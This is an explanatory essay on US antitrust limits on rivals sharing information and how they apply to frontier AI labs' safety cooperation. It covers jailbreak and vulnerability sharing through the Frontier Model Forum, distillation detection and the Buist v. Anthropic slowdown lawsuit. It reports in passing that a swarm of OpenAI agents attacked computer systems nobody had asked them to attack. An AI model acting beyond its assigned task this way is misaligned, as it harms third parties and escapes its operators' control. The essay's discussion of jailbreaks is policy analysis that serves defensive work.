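# Antitrust limits on information exchange between competitors, and AI labs' collaboration on safety

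## United States v. Container Corp. and the law on rivals sharing information

Antitrust law protects competition between firms. Its best-known rule forbids rivals to fix prices, but the law also limits what rivals may tell each other, because sharing information can weaken competition even when nobody has agreed on a price. Lawyers use the term "information exchange" for rivals passing business or technical information to one another, directly or through a third party.

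The leading cases on information sharing between rivals concern lumber, cardboard boxes and oil-company salaries. The rules now matter to frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. These labs compete for customers and staff, but they also want to warn each other about vulnerabilities, pool incident reports and compare safety test results. Some would go further and agree to slow down. That would be an output restraint, an agreement between rivals to produce, release or improve less than they would if competing. It carries much more legal risk than passing on a warning. The modern American law on sharing starts with United States v. Container Corp., a 1969 case about corrugated boxes.

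### How information alone can hold prices up

A seller that cuts its price hopes to win business before its rivals respond. Suppose two firms make identical boxes at a cost of $6 each, charge $10, and split a customer's order of 1,000 boxes evenly. Each earns $2,000. If one firm quietly offers $9 and takes the whole order, it earns $3,000. But if the other firm learns of the offer at once and matches it, they split the order at $9 and earn $1,500 each. A firm that expects its rival to find out and match has no reason to cut its price, so the price stays at $10 even though the two never discussed what to charge.

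Competitively sensitive information is any information that would help a rival predict or match a firm's conduct. Prices are the most obvious example, but costs, capacity and release plans also qualify. A company that knows its competitor will not launch anything before autumn can more safely delay its own launch.

There are also reasonable arguments for letting rivals share information. Firms that know the state of their market waste less on overproduction, and a newcomer can see what price it has to beat. *Antitrust Implications of the Exchange of Price Information Among Competitors*, a note on *Container Corp.* in the *Michigan Law Review*, cites Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes's view that commerce works best when traders know the facts and can use them to make forecasts. In 1921 the Supreme Court condemned a scheme in which hardwood manufacturers sent their trade association daily reports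 of individual sales. But in 1925 it allowed makers of maple flooring to circulate average costs and other statistics that did not identify the parties to any sale.

### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

All these cases fall under section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which bans agreements between separate firms "in restraint of trade". A firm that acts alone cannot violate it. Because almost any contract restrains somebody's trade, the courts read the ban as covering only unreasonable restraints, and they have two ways of deciding which restraints are unreasonable.

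Some agreements are per se illegal, which means a court condemns them without examining their effects or the reasons for them. Price-fixing is the standard example, and agreements between rivals to divide a market are another. Once the plaintiff proves the agreement, the defendants have essentially lost.

Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, a fuller test that weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. In *United States v. Topco Associates* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court listed factors that courts consider, including the facts peculiar to the business and the restraint's nature, effects, and history. Because the test weighs effects on competition, it is doubtful that a defendant can count safety as a benefit. The same problem arises in the lawsuit over slowing AI development.

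The Justice Department can bring civil or criminal antitrust cases. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can challenge the same conduct under its own statute, but only in civil proceedings. State attorneys general can also sue, and private parties who have been harmed can sue for three times their damages plus legal fees.

These plaintiffs do not have to wait for one another. The litigation over RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, is a current example. Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026), a law firm's review of enforcement, reports that the Justice Department reached a proposed settlement with another large landlord in its RealPage case during the third quarter of 2026. Meanwhile, a federal court let a group of state attorneys general pursue their own claims against RealPage and three landlords, and the District of Columbia won further settlements in a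 parallel case. States and private plaintiffs could likewise still sue a frontier lab that had a favorable letter from federal enforcers.

### The box makers

The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Container Corporation of America* (1969) concerned price information exchanged among eighteen companies, which shipped about 90% of the corrugated boxes from plants in the southeastern United States. When a company wanted to know what a competitor had last charged or quoted a particular customer, it asked the competitor, which usually answered and expected the same favour later. These exchanges were irregular, and a company could often find the figure in its own records or get it from the customer. No company promised to charge a given price, and any of them could stop answering. The government brought a civil suit under section 1, lost at trial and appealed.

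Justice William O. Douglas, writing for the majority, first considered whether the companies had an agreement. He found that they did, because a company that asked a competitor for a price and received it was affirming its own willingness to answer next time. The three dissenters accepted this part of the decision. Competitors who habitually answer each other's questions can therefore satisfy section 1's requirement of an agreement, even without a contract or a secret meeting, and disputes over an exchange will usually be about its effects.

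Douglas relied on the structure of the market to show the exchange's effects. Relatively few sellers dominated it. Boxes made to the same specification were identical across sellers, so customers chose on price. Demand was inelastic because buyers ordered boxes for their immediate needs and would not order more if the price fell. In such a market, a seller whose rivals know about its price cut keeps the same share of business at a lower return, as with the $10 box. The companies also had manuals that let them work out a competitor's price for a specific order, even when the information they got by telephone or letter was fragmentary. A company that knew a competitor's price usually matched it. Douglas found the inference that the exchange had chilled price competition "irresistible."

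Some of the facts fit this badly. Prices had been falling, and a newcomer needed only $50,000 to $75,000 to set up. Over the eight years the complaint covered, the number of manufacturers had grown from 30 to 51 and the number of plants from 49 to 98. Douglas answered that the companies had stabilised prices "though at a downward level", and that section 1 forbids stabilising prices as much as raising them.

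Douglas also explained that the box makers should lose, though the flooring makers had won in 1925, because the box makers named customers while the flooring makers circulated averages. Cement manufacturers who also won in 1925 had exchanged information about specific customers, but they did so to catch contractors who were tricking them into delivering more cement than a job needed. The purpose of an exchange could therefore matter, at least where the firms were protecting themselves against fraud.

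Justice Abe Fortas joined the majority but wrote separately to say that exchanging prices should not be per se illegal. He looked for evidence of an actual effect, not just a theoretical probability of harm, and found some, "although not overwhelming". In most instances, a company that had learned a competitor's price quoted substantially the same one. In some periods when companies stopped exchanging prices, unusually sharp price cuts followed.

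Justice Thurgood Marshall, joined in dissent by Justices Harlan and Stewart, thought the record showed an industry that was competing. The defendants were 18 of 51 producers. Because entry was so cheap and demand was growing, Marshall thought it just as logical to expect the smaller and newer sellers to cut prices to grow. The trial court had found that each company set its own prices and often went below a competitor's to win an order. The government had called no customer as a witness and offered no evidence about profits. Marshall also pointed to findings that, after the exchanges stopped, some companies' pricing stayed essentially the same and prices rose in some cases.

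Marshall was probably right on the facts. Easy entry usually prevents tacit coordination, and nobody had compared the companies that exchanged prices with any that did not. The majority was willing to infer harm from market structure and the kind of information involved, which makes the decision uncomfortable for any concentrated industry. The later law settled close to Fortas's position.

### From Gypsum to Todd v. Exxon

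Douglas had used the language of the per se rule but analyzed the market as courts do under the rule of reason, so lawyers could not tell which test applied. In a 1975 banking case, the Supreme Court cleared up part of the confusion by saying that passing on price information is not by itself a per se violation.

The U.S. Supreme Court stated the law more fully in *United States v. United States Gypsum Co.* (1978). Makers of gypsum board had been calling each other to verify the discounts that customers said a competitor had offered. When the government prosecuted them criminally, they argued that another statute let them match a competitor's discount in good faith, and that they had to verify the discount first. The Court refused to exempt such calls from section 1. It also held that a criminal antitrust conviction requires proof of intent, so an engineer who tells a competitor about a security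 flaw in good faith is unlikely to face criminal charges.

Lawyers still use one footnote from *Gypsum*. In it, the Court wrote that exchanges of price data and other information do not invariably harm competition and can make markets more competitive. Courts should look most of all at the structure of the industry and the nature of the information. The Court also warned that exchanges of current prices have "the greatest potential for generating anti-competitive effects" and said it had consistently found them unlawful.

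Sotomayor (2001), in *Todd v. Exxon Corp*, turned the footnote into a practical list. Sonia Sotomayor, later a Supreme Court justice, was then a judge on the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit, which covers New York. Roberta Todd had sued fourteen oil and petrochemical companies on behalf of current and former Exxon employees. She alleged that the companies shared detailed pay data and used it to hold down the salaries of managers, professionals and technical staff. The trial judge dismissed the suit, but the appeals court revived it. The appeals court had to take Todd's allegations as true at that stage, and it did not find that the companies had broken the law.

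Sotomayor first distinguished two kinds of claim. A plaintiff can use an exchange of information as evidence that firms secretly fixed prices, in which case the per se rule applies to the price-fixing. A plaintiff can also challenge the exchange itself without alleging price-fixing, and the court then applies the full rule of reason. Todd had brought the second kind of claim.

Sotomayor first considered market structure, which was much like that of the box industry. The fourteen companies employed 80 to 90% of the relevant workforce, on Todd's definition of the market. The companies objected that jobs, unlike boxes, are not interchangeable. Sotomayor replied that the companies had made them so. According to the complaint, they matched their jobs against 155 benchmark positions at Chevron and agreed on percentage adjustments for the differences, so that they could compare a geologist's pay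 at one company with a geologist's pay at another. Shared benchmark scores similarly make different AI models easier to compare, so a court might not accept that frontier labs' products are too varied for coordination.

Then came the information itself:

- Age. Past data are the safest, current data are suspect, and plans for the future are worst. The oil companies allegedly shared all three, including salary budgets for the coming year.
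- Specificity. Industry averages are better than figures that point to a particular firm or transaction. A consulting firm, Towers Perrin, compiled the oil companies' data, but a participant could ask for subsets covering as few as three competitors. A third party in the middle did not cure that.
- Public availability. If buyers can see the data too, they can bargain with it. The employees whose pay was in the surveys never saw them.

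Sotomayor was also troubled by the meetings, at least three a year, where the companies' personnel staff allegedly discussed the figures and assured one another that they would use them in setting pay. Meetings are lawful in themselves, but frequent ones make it easier for companies to check that they are all keeping pay in line with one another.

Defendants can win under these factors. McWane, which made iron pipe fittings, fought FTC charges over an exchange of sales data through a trade association. According to the law firm Robins Kaplan, the FTC's chief administrative law judge applied the *Todd* list and cleared the exchange because the data were too aggregated to be of much use for monitoring a competitor. But even aggregated information can serve an anticompetitive function, according to a statement discussed in The Sling, an antitrust commentary site. The Sling adds that the government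 sued RealPage and Agri Stats, a company that circulates data among meat processors, on the basis that an exchange can be unlawful even if it isn't a tool for open collusion.

Nearly all of this law concerns prices and wages. A report that a certain kind of prompt defeats a model's safeguards contains no price, and it is hard to see how a rival could use it to reduce competition. The factors are harder to satisfy when the report also reveals the lab's upcoming releases or how much computing power it has.

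### The safety zones

A list of factors is more useful to a judge ruling on a past exchange than to a company lawyer advising on a planned one. For about three decades, the Justice Department and the FTC gave companies clearer guidance through safety zones, conditions under which the agencies said they would normally not sue. The safety zones never bound courts or private plaintiffs.

The one for information exchange appeared in the agencies' 1996 policy statements on health care. It covered surveys of prices and wages among hospitals and other providers, and lawyers in other industries came to treat it as a template. It had these conditions:

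- a third party managed the survey;
- the data were more than three months old;
- at least five providers contributed to each published statistic, and none accounted for more than 25% of it;
- nobody could work out a particular provider's figures from the result.

Each condition addresses one of the concerns raised in *Container* and *Todd*. The conditions work well for a salary survey but are poorly suited to a security warning. If a lab waited three months to warn the others about an attack on their models, the warning would come too late, and if it hid which model was affected, it might be useless. This mismatch matters less than it seems, because the zone dealt with prices and pay, and an exchange outside it was not necessarily illegal.

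The agencies' 2000 guidelines on collaborations among competitors added two more safety zones. The general one covered a collaboration whose participants together held no more than 20% of each market it might affect. Two of the largest frontier labs would probably exceed that in any market defined around frontier models. The other zone covered joint research projects, whatever the participants' market share, if at least three other independently controlled efforts had the specialised assets and the incentive to do closely similar research.

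Suppose six labs can work at the frontier, and two of them start a joint project on detecting when a model conceals its reasoning. If each of the other four could and would do similar work alone, four independent efforts remain and the project qualifies for the zone. A project with three participants also qualifies, because three labs remain outside it, but one with four or more does not. For *n* capable labs and *k* participants, the condition is *n* − *k* ≥ 3. The zone therefore gave the least assurance to projects that every lab joins, which are often the ones safety researchers want most.

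Much depends on who counts as capable of doing the research. If it requires access to the internals of unreleased frontier models, only the labs qualify. If researchers can do it on models whose weights anyone may download, then universities, non-profit institutes and the companies that publish those models may also count, and even a six-lab project might leave three independent efforts outside it. Lawyers drafting such a project would have wanted evidence of who could do the research.

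Neither zone from 2000 protected per se illegal agreements. If the six labs also promised to hold back new models until their project was finished, that promise would be an output restraint, and attaching it to a research project would not bring it inside the zone. A project that fell outside the zone only because it had too many participants faced the ordinary rule of reason, under which the agencies regarded many collaborations as lawful.

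### Withdrawal, and an unfinished replacement

The Justice Department and the FTC have withdrawn all of these zones without replacing them. The Justice Department withdrew the health-care statements in February 2023, describing them as outdated and too permissive about information sharing, and the FTC followed in July. In December 2024 the two agencies also withdrew the 2000 guidelines, saying that court decisions and new technology had made them outdated.

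The withdrawals did not change section 1 or the case law, so a court would analyse an exchange between frontier labs today much as it would have in 2022. But companies lost a published statement of when the agencies would not take action against them, including a number that a cautious lawyer could cite.

On 23 February 2026 the agencies opened a joint inquiry into new guidance. In the FTC's announcement, its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the previous administration had acted "entirely out of spite and resentment" and left millions of businesses without guidance. Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, called replacing the guidelines "key to promoting certainty". The agencies asked which topics needed guidance and gave joint licensing, algorithmic pricing, information and data sharing, and collaborations over labour as examples. They did not list AI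 safety, but some commenters raised it. Comments were due by 24 April.

The agencies appear not to have issued replacement guidelines by early December 2026. They were still revising the old ones at the start of July, according to *The Prompt* (2026), a regular survey of antitrust experts by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, an American business lobby. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reported on 17 November that most of the experts it had asked about safety cooperation between AI firms opposed an exemption but saw value in agency guidance. They would be unlikely to say this if new guidelines already covered the subject, though this evidence is indirect. Law360's *Contact Lens Rule's Evolution Steers FTC Guidance Program*, from October, also mentions a recently announced FTC guidance programme meant partly to safeguard competition, but it is unclear whether the programme will cover collaborations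 between rivals.

Enforcers have given few other hints about how they would treat the labs. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that in September a senior American official said they needed to hear more about possible collaborations on AI safety before deciding whether these were a problem.

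## Sharing safety information through the Frontier Model Forum

The labs share safety information mainly through the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023 without waiting for new guidelines. Their joint announcement, published by Google as *Frontier Model Forum*, offered membership to organisations that build frontier models, show a strong commitment to safety and take part in the forum's work. Amazon and Meta have since joined, which makes six members.

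### The March 2025 agreement

By March 2025 all the members had signed a voluntary agreement to share information. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the FMF spent the year before that working out the scope with the members' technical experts and lawyers. The agreement covers three kinds of information:

- Vulnerabilities: flaws that let someone defeat a model's safeguards. Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse, belong here.
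- Threats: attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it, including who is behind them and what technical traces they leave.
- Capabilities of concern: abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon, attacking computer networks or operating autonomously.

Information about a model's capabilities comes closest to being a commercial secret. A model that can find software flaws unaided is a danger to the public and also something customers will pay for, so a lab that warns its rivals about this ability may also reveal what it is about to sell.

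By February 2026 the members had exchanged information about security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The FMF also used the agreement to write guidance and build test sets for dual-use prompts, which could come from a legitimate researcher or an attacker. The FMF says the sharing has made members' models safer, but outsiders have little evidence to check this claim.

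The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) sets out two rules that limit sharing. Anything a member shares must relate to one of the three categories, and recipients may use it only for nine listed purposes, including safety evaluations, incident response and fixing their own security gaps. The published terms do not list forbidden topics, but prices, customer lists and launch dates fit none of the categories on their own. Under the terms, a member that learned of a rival's new capability could not use that knowledge to plan a product.

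The rule on scope is easier to enforce than the rule on use, because an executive who hears that a rival has a much stronger model cannot forget it when the company next discusses its own launch. A court would probably accept the terms as evidence of a legitimate purpose but still ask what the members could do with the information.

The FMF's role as intermediary does not settle whether an exchange is lawful. In *Todd*, a consulting firm compiled the oil companies' pay data, but its involvement did not remove the antitrust concern. American Action Forum's *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Information Exchanges* argues that the withdrawal of the 2000 guidelines left third parties uncertain too.

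### What a rival could learn from each item

Felstead (2025), an AI policy fellow, surveys the law in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* and considers most safety collaboration unlikely to raise serious antitrust concerns. Felstead's exceptions include sharing projected release dates, pricing plans and access to unreleased models. The table below analyzes six concrete items using the factors from *Gypsum* and *Todd*. No court or agency appears to have decided any of these cases.

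| Item | What a rival could infer about commercial plans | What would lower the risk | Likely risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak | Almost nothing | Leave out customers and unreleased models; publish after the labs have fixed the flaw | Low |
| An incident report | Perhaps a customer's name, the scale of use or a product still in testing | Remove those details; give the full version only to a government body | Low to moderate |
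| Evaluation results for a released model | Little, because the rival can buy access and run its own tests | Publish them | Low |
| The same results for an unreleased model | That a new model exists, how strong it is and roughly when it might go on sale | Wait until release, or have an outside evaluator pass on only the hazard | Moderate to high |
| A release date | How long the rival can hold back its own launch | Announce it to everyone, or keep it private | High |
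| A safety budget | Part of the lab's costs, and how little the rival could spend without falling behind | Use old figures that a third party has averaged across several labs | Moderate; high for future budgets |

Jailbreaks are the easy case under antitrust law. Suppose a lab finds a prompt that extracts weapons instructions from its own model and suspects that it works on others. Its rivals need to get the prompt and a description of the failure quickly. They could use the flaw in a sales pitch against the lab, which would not reduce competition but gives the lab a commercial reason to keep quiet.

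Information about incidents needs more editing before a lab shares it with rivals. The FMF distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting, which it defines as formally notifying a government authority. Rivals learn nothing from such a notice as long as the authority keeps it confidential. The FMF prefers voluntary sharing for near misses and early warning signs that fall below the threshold for a formal report, and the lab must then remove the commercial details itself.

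Sharing results for an unreleased model raises a much harder antitrust question. In March, a lab might tell its rivals that its next model completes 60% of a set of hacking tasks, while its current model completes 35%. A rival with a model that completes 70% and is ready for April would learn that it could wait until summer and probably still lead. If it waited, its customers would get the better model months later, though nobody had agreed to a delay. But a rival whose model completes 50% might hurry or cut its price, so the exchange could also increase competition. Under *Container* and *Todd*, a court would ask which response is more likely, given the number of competitors and how similar their products are.

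When a lab's testing finds a dangerous skill in a model, other labs need to know that models of the same generation may acquire it, and how to test for it. They seldom need the score or the model's name. An outside evaluator could pass on the warning without either, although among six companies the source may be easy to guess.

A release date has little safety value by itself. If a lab announces the date publicly, customers can use it too, a factor the court in *Todd* treated as favouring an exchange. Any promise to move the date would be an output restraint, which is the subject of the 2026 lawsuit over an alleged pact to slow development.

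Averaging hides each lab's safety budget only if enough labs contribute. If two labs contribute, each can recover the other's figure by doubling the average and subtracting its own. Even five may not be enough. If they spent $40 million, $20 million, $15 million, $15 million and $10 million, they would fail the 1996 safety zone's 25% cap, because the largest accounts for 40% of the total. In its *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* of May 2026, ITIF, an American technology-policy think tank, asked the agencies to restore that zone and widen protection for aggregated, anonymised or sufficiently old data. These changes would suit budget figures but do almost nothing for an urgent warning about a jailbreak.

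### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's models and published the results. They had no antitrust exemption, and the antitrust agencies had withdrawn their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) points out that the companies tested only models they had already released.

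That choice kept the legal risk low. Either company could have bought access to the other's models and tested them, so the results revealed little about future products. The companies also published their findings, so customers could use them to choose between the two, which if anything helps competition.

Felstead suggests that the companies may have avoided unreleased models for fear of regulatory scrutiny. This is possible, but even without that fear, a lab would have a commercial reason not to give an unreleased product to its closest rival. The exercise shows that labs can test each other's released models under existing law, but it is weak evidence about what keeps them from going further.

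### Identifying distillation and countering it

Distillation means training one model on another's answers, and it has many legitimate uses. In adversarial distillation, a company queries a rival's model at scale, against its terms of use, to collect answers for training. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reported in early 2026 that Chinese companies were doing this to their models. The resulting model gains much of the original's ability without its safeguards. If its developer releases it for anyone to download, the original lab can do nothing to stop its misuse.

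A lab that sees only its own traffic can miss a distillation campaign. A distiller might open hundreds of accounts at each of three labs and spread its questions among them so thinly that no account looks unusual. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* lists evidence labs could usefully compare: account details, network origins, patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts. Hashing turns each prompt into a short code, and two labs can compare codes to find out whether they received the same prompt without showing each other the text.

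On 6 April 2026, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies had begun sharing information through the FMF to detect these attempts. Two months later, the FMF's executive director, Chris Meserole, described how limited the effort was.

Meserole told a House subcommittee on 4 June that the FMF had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discussing how to identify distillation (Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). Meserole also said, "We have not had a conversation about how to counter it." When the chairman returned to the subject, Meserole blamed a lack of clarity about what the law permits.

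*Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026), the prepared statement, is milder. It asks for clear guidance on which security information companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and a footnote adds that clarity about distillation would be especially valuable. The remark about never having discussed countermeasures came only in answer to a question.

The FMF's distinction between identifying and countering reflects a legal one. Comparing hashed prompts and suspect accounts resembles the cement manufacturers' exchange of customer details to guard against fraud, which the Supreme Court allowed in 1925. If each lab then decides for itself whether to close an account, the labs have a good defence.

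An agreement among the labs to close the same accounts is riskier, because it is a joint decision about whom to serve, and courts have sometimes condemned group boycotts without a full inquiry into their effects. The Just Security article also discusses limiting new models to trusted customers at first, to delay copying. It accepts that labs would have to coordinate for this to work, since a distiller needs access to only one of several comparable models. It also accepts that this coordination could resemble an output restraint.

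The Chinese companies are competitors whose cheap models take business from the labs. Joint measures against distillation would therefore protect the labs' revenue as well as the public, which advocates of joint action tend to overlook. That does not make the measures unlawful, but a court would want to know whether they went further than stopping deceptive access, for example by shutting out start-ups that distil with permission.

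A company acting alone avoids these problems. At the same hearing, Sandra Joyce, who leads Google's threat intelligence group, said that in January Google took down a network that distillers and other attackers used to hide their locations. More than 500 threat actors had been using it.

### Whether antitrust fear is what holds the labs back

No American agency appears to have challenged AI companies for sharing safety information. The Just Security article describes only the fear of such a case, though citing a real one would have helped its argument. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that antitrust should not stand in the way of legitimate sharing of information about cybersecurity threats, and many jailbreak and threat reports closely resemble that kind of information. Felstead adds that investigations are expensive and that enforcers do not open them merely because competitors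 work together.

Still, the fear has some basis. Enforcers were already investigating AI companies' deals and collaborations in 2024, when Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* called for oversight that would encourage safety work without enabling anticompetitive alliances. Private plaintiffs can also sue, even if the agencies see no violation.

The labs have said for years that antitrust law hinders their collaboration on safety. According to Felstead, Anthropic asked American regulators in 2024 for guidance on "permissible AI industry safety coordination". Just Security reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind have made similar appeals. It also reports that employees of leading developers often say off the record that company lawyers' antitrust worries are a central reason they do not collaborate more. In a 2024 analysis quoted by Just Security, the Institute for Law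 & AI, a research organisation, predicted that without guidance or a safe harbour, in-house lawyers were "unlikely to allow any significant cooperation or communication" among ordinary employees.

These sources have a stake in the question. The labs would benefit from legal protection, and they can easily blame antitrust law for a lack of cooperation when they might not want to cooperate anyway. The Just Security article was written by people who developed their own legislative proposal and gave input on the exemption bill now before Congress. Meserole told the subcommittee that the FMF does not advocate particular policies, but its members are the companies that would gain from clearer rules.

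The labs have also collaborated more than the 2024 prediction might suggest. They signed the FMF agreement, tested each other's models and began comparing evidence of distillation, all without new guidance. But these were formal projects that lawyers had time to shape. The prediction was about researchers who want to contact a counterpart at another company directly, and according to an article in Just Security, in-house lawyers still find the law too unclear to approve that.

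Explanations other than antitrust fit much of the reluctance equally well. The FMF says that sharing suffers when companies fear competitive disadvantage, regulators or lawsuits. The Just Security article acknowledges that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may play a part. A lab that reports a weakness may embarrass itself, and one that shares a good defence gives up an advantage. Labs may also have too few practical ways to pass on a warning, which an antitrust exemption would not fix. Axios reports that Logan Graham, who heads Anthropic's frontier red team, told lawmakers that companies need quick channels for sharing sensitive threat information with one another.

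Distillation helps to show whether rivalry or legal caution limits sharing. Rivalry should matter least there, because the labs have a common adversary and all lose when it succeeds. Yet the FMF was cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and by June 2026 it had not discussed countermeasures. Its members were already exchanging jailbreaks that could embarrass them, so legal caution explains this pattern better than rivalry does. The labs may have had other worries, such as exposing their customers' data, but antitrust was probably the main obstacle to discussing countermeasures. Antitrust risk is a much less convincing reason for a lab to withhold an ordinary vulnerability.

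Some gaps in sharing result from who belongs to the FMF, not from what members' lawyers will approve. According to Just Security, SpaceXAI is not a member, and neither is any start-up or smaller company. In February 2026 the FMF said it planned to try sharing with other frontier companies. Wider membership would get warnings to more of the people who need them, but it would also increase the share of the market taking part in the exchange, and a large share counted against the box makers in *Container*.

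## Agreeing to slow AI development: Buist v. Anthropic

A lab that learns a rival's test results can still launch its own model whenever it likes, so a plaintiff challenging the exchange has to show that the lab probably used what it learned to compete less aggressively. If the two labs instead promise each other not to launch before summer, a court has much less to infer, because the promise itself delays the product. A plaintiff can attack the promise as an output restraint, which courts ordinarily treat as per se illegal between rivals.

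Safety researchers often describe AI development as a collective action problem in which all the labs might prefer to slow down, but each expects to lose ground if it slows alone. Felstead (2026) therefore argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a pause by a single lab would accomplish little. Cartel members face the same problem, because they all gain if everyone cuts production, but each gains more by cheating. Antitrust law tries to keep firms from solving this problem, so the commitments that would make a slowdown work are the ones most likely to be illegal.

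### The statements of September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a slowdown. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI agents had recently attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei thought that a more capable swarm could have done catastrophic damage. The plan had three steps:

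- Embedded evaluators. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this on its own.
- Democratic coordination. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress".
- Global coordination. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

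The middle step raises the antitrust problem. Amodei acknowledged that some coordination would be "legally challenging" and would need government support. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the essay asked the government to mediate between the labs or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Amodei wrote that pacing meant companies would take the time they needed to make their models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. It did not mean halting training or technical progress.

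Other executives replied the same day, and the plaintiffs later relied on their replies (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*). Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed "that we need to pace the frontier" and committed OpenAI to the first step. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the essay the right path forward and connected it with an industry standards body he had proposed two months earlier.

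Two days later Altman said that AI progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be". He welcomed a federal framework of safety requirements but, Fortune reports, thought OpenAI could start building confidence in its safety without an antitrust exemption or a new law. On 15 September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks. Lehane also saw no need for a waiver, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

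### The complaint

On 18 September four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in northern California. *Buist v. Anthropic* has a single count, under section 1. The plaintiffs argue that an agreement between rivals to improve their products more slowly restrains output and quality. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide, and they ask for a jury trial, triple damages and an injunction against the alleged agreement.

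Unlike most antitrust plaintiffs, who allege a secret deal, these plaintiffs say the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that they cite no internal documents, confidential witnesses or meeting minutes, and that they do not accuse the companies of inventing the safety concerns. Their lead attorney, Nick Rowley, even warned that AI could escape human control, and said this would happen if private deals between profit-seeking companies governed its safety.

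The plaintiffs do allege some private contact. In July 2026, executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed a statement saying each company faced "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The plaintiffs say a working group of company representatives has met regularly since then.

By 3 October the plaintiffs had served all four companies, and none had responded. OpenAI's response was due on 14 October and the others' a day later. As of early December, no court appears to have ruled on any part of the claim, and the first case conference is set for 23 December.

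### Agreement or parallel choices

Any lab may lawfully slow down on its own, even if it expects the others to follow and slows down for that reason. The plaintiffs therefore have to allege facts that suggest an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court dismissed a suit against regional telephone companies that had stayed out of each other's territories. One company's chief executive had said publicly that competing in a neighbour's territory would not be right, but the Court thought each company could easily have reached the same decision alone.

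The best precedent for the plaintiffs is *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939). A Texas cinema chain wrote to eight film distributors demanding minimum ticket prices at rival cinemas, and each distributor could see that the others had received the letter. The distributors accepted the main demands. The Court held that competitors can form a conspiracy by accepting an invitation to join a common plan, even if they never speak to one another. The plaintiffs can present Amodei's essay as such an invitation and the replies as acceptances.

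They can also point to a motive. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A lab that slows alone loses customers to faster rivals, and a pact would prevent that loss. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors at the time and preparing to go public. Limiting everyone's progress could help the leader most, because its rivals would catch up more slowly.

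The companies have a good argument that nobody accepted a limit. Nobody named a date, a model, a cap on computing power or a rate of progress. Altman committed OpenAI to embedded evaluators, and hiring evaluators does not reduce output. When he refused to wait for an exemption, he was referring to building confidence in safety, which labs can do without slowing down. Amodei said that parts of the plan needed government support, which reads more like a proposal for a future arrangement than a description of an existing one.

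The July statement could help either side. It shows that the companies wanted to slow down and felt unable to do so alone, which gave them a reason to make a pact. It also suggests that they did not have one in July.

Competitors' public statements can help an antitrust claim survive a motion to dismiss without being enough to win the case. In 2016 a federal judge in Washington let passengers pursue a claim that the four largest American airlines had agreed to limit the number of seats they offered. The passengers relied partly on executives' public remarks about "capacity discipline". In another case, passengers accused Delta and AirTran of using calls with investors to coordinate a fee for checked bags. Their claim survived a motion to dismiss but failed in 2017 because the evidence did not rule out that the airlines had acted independently.

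*Buist* could easily follow the same course as the baggage-fee case. The talks between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google may be enough for the plaintiffs to survive a motion to dismiss and get discovery of those companies' files. To win, they would probably need to find a specific limit in those files. SpaceXAI has a better chance of early dismissal. Neither the July statement nor Lehane's account of the talks mentions it, and agreeing that "Dario is right" does not commit a company to anything.

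### Which test a court would use

If the plaintiffs prove an agreement, which test applies will depend on what the labs agreed to do. Felstead analyzes a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which labs test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its lab stops developing it and notifies the others, which then stop work on similar models. Work resumes once the labs have dealt with the danger and met agreed safety thresholds.

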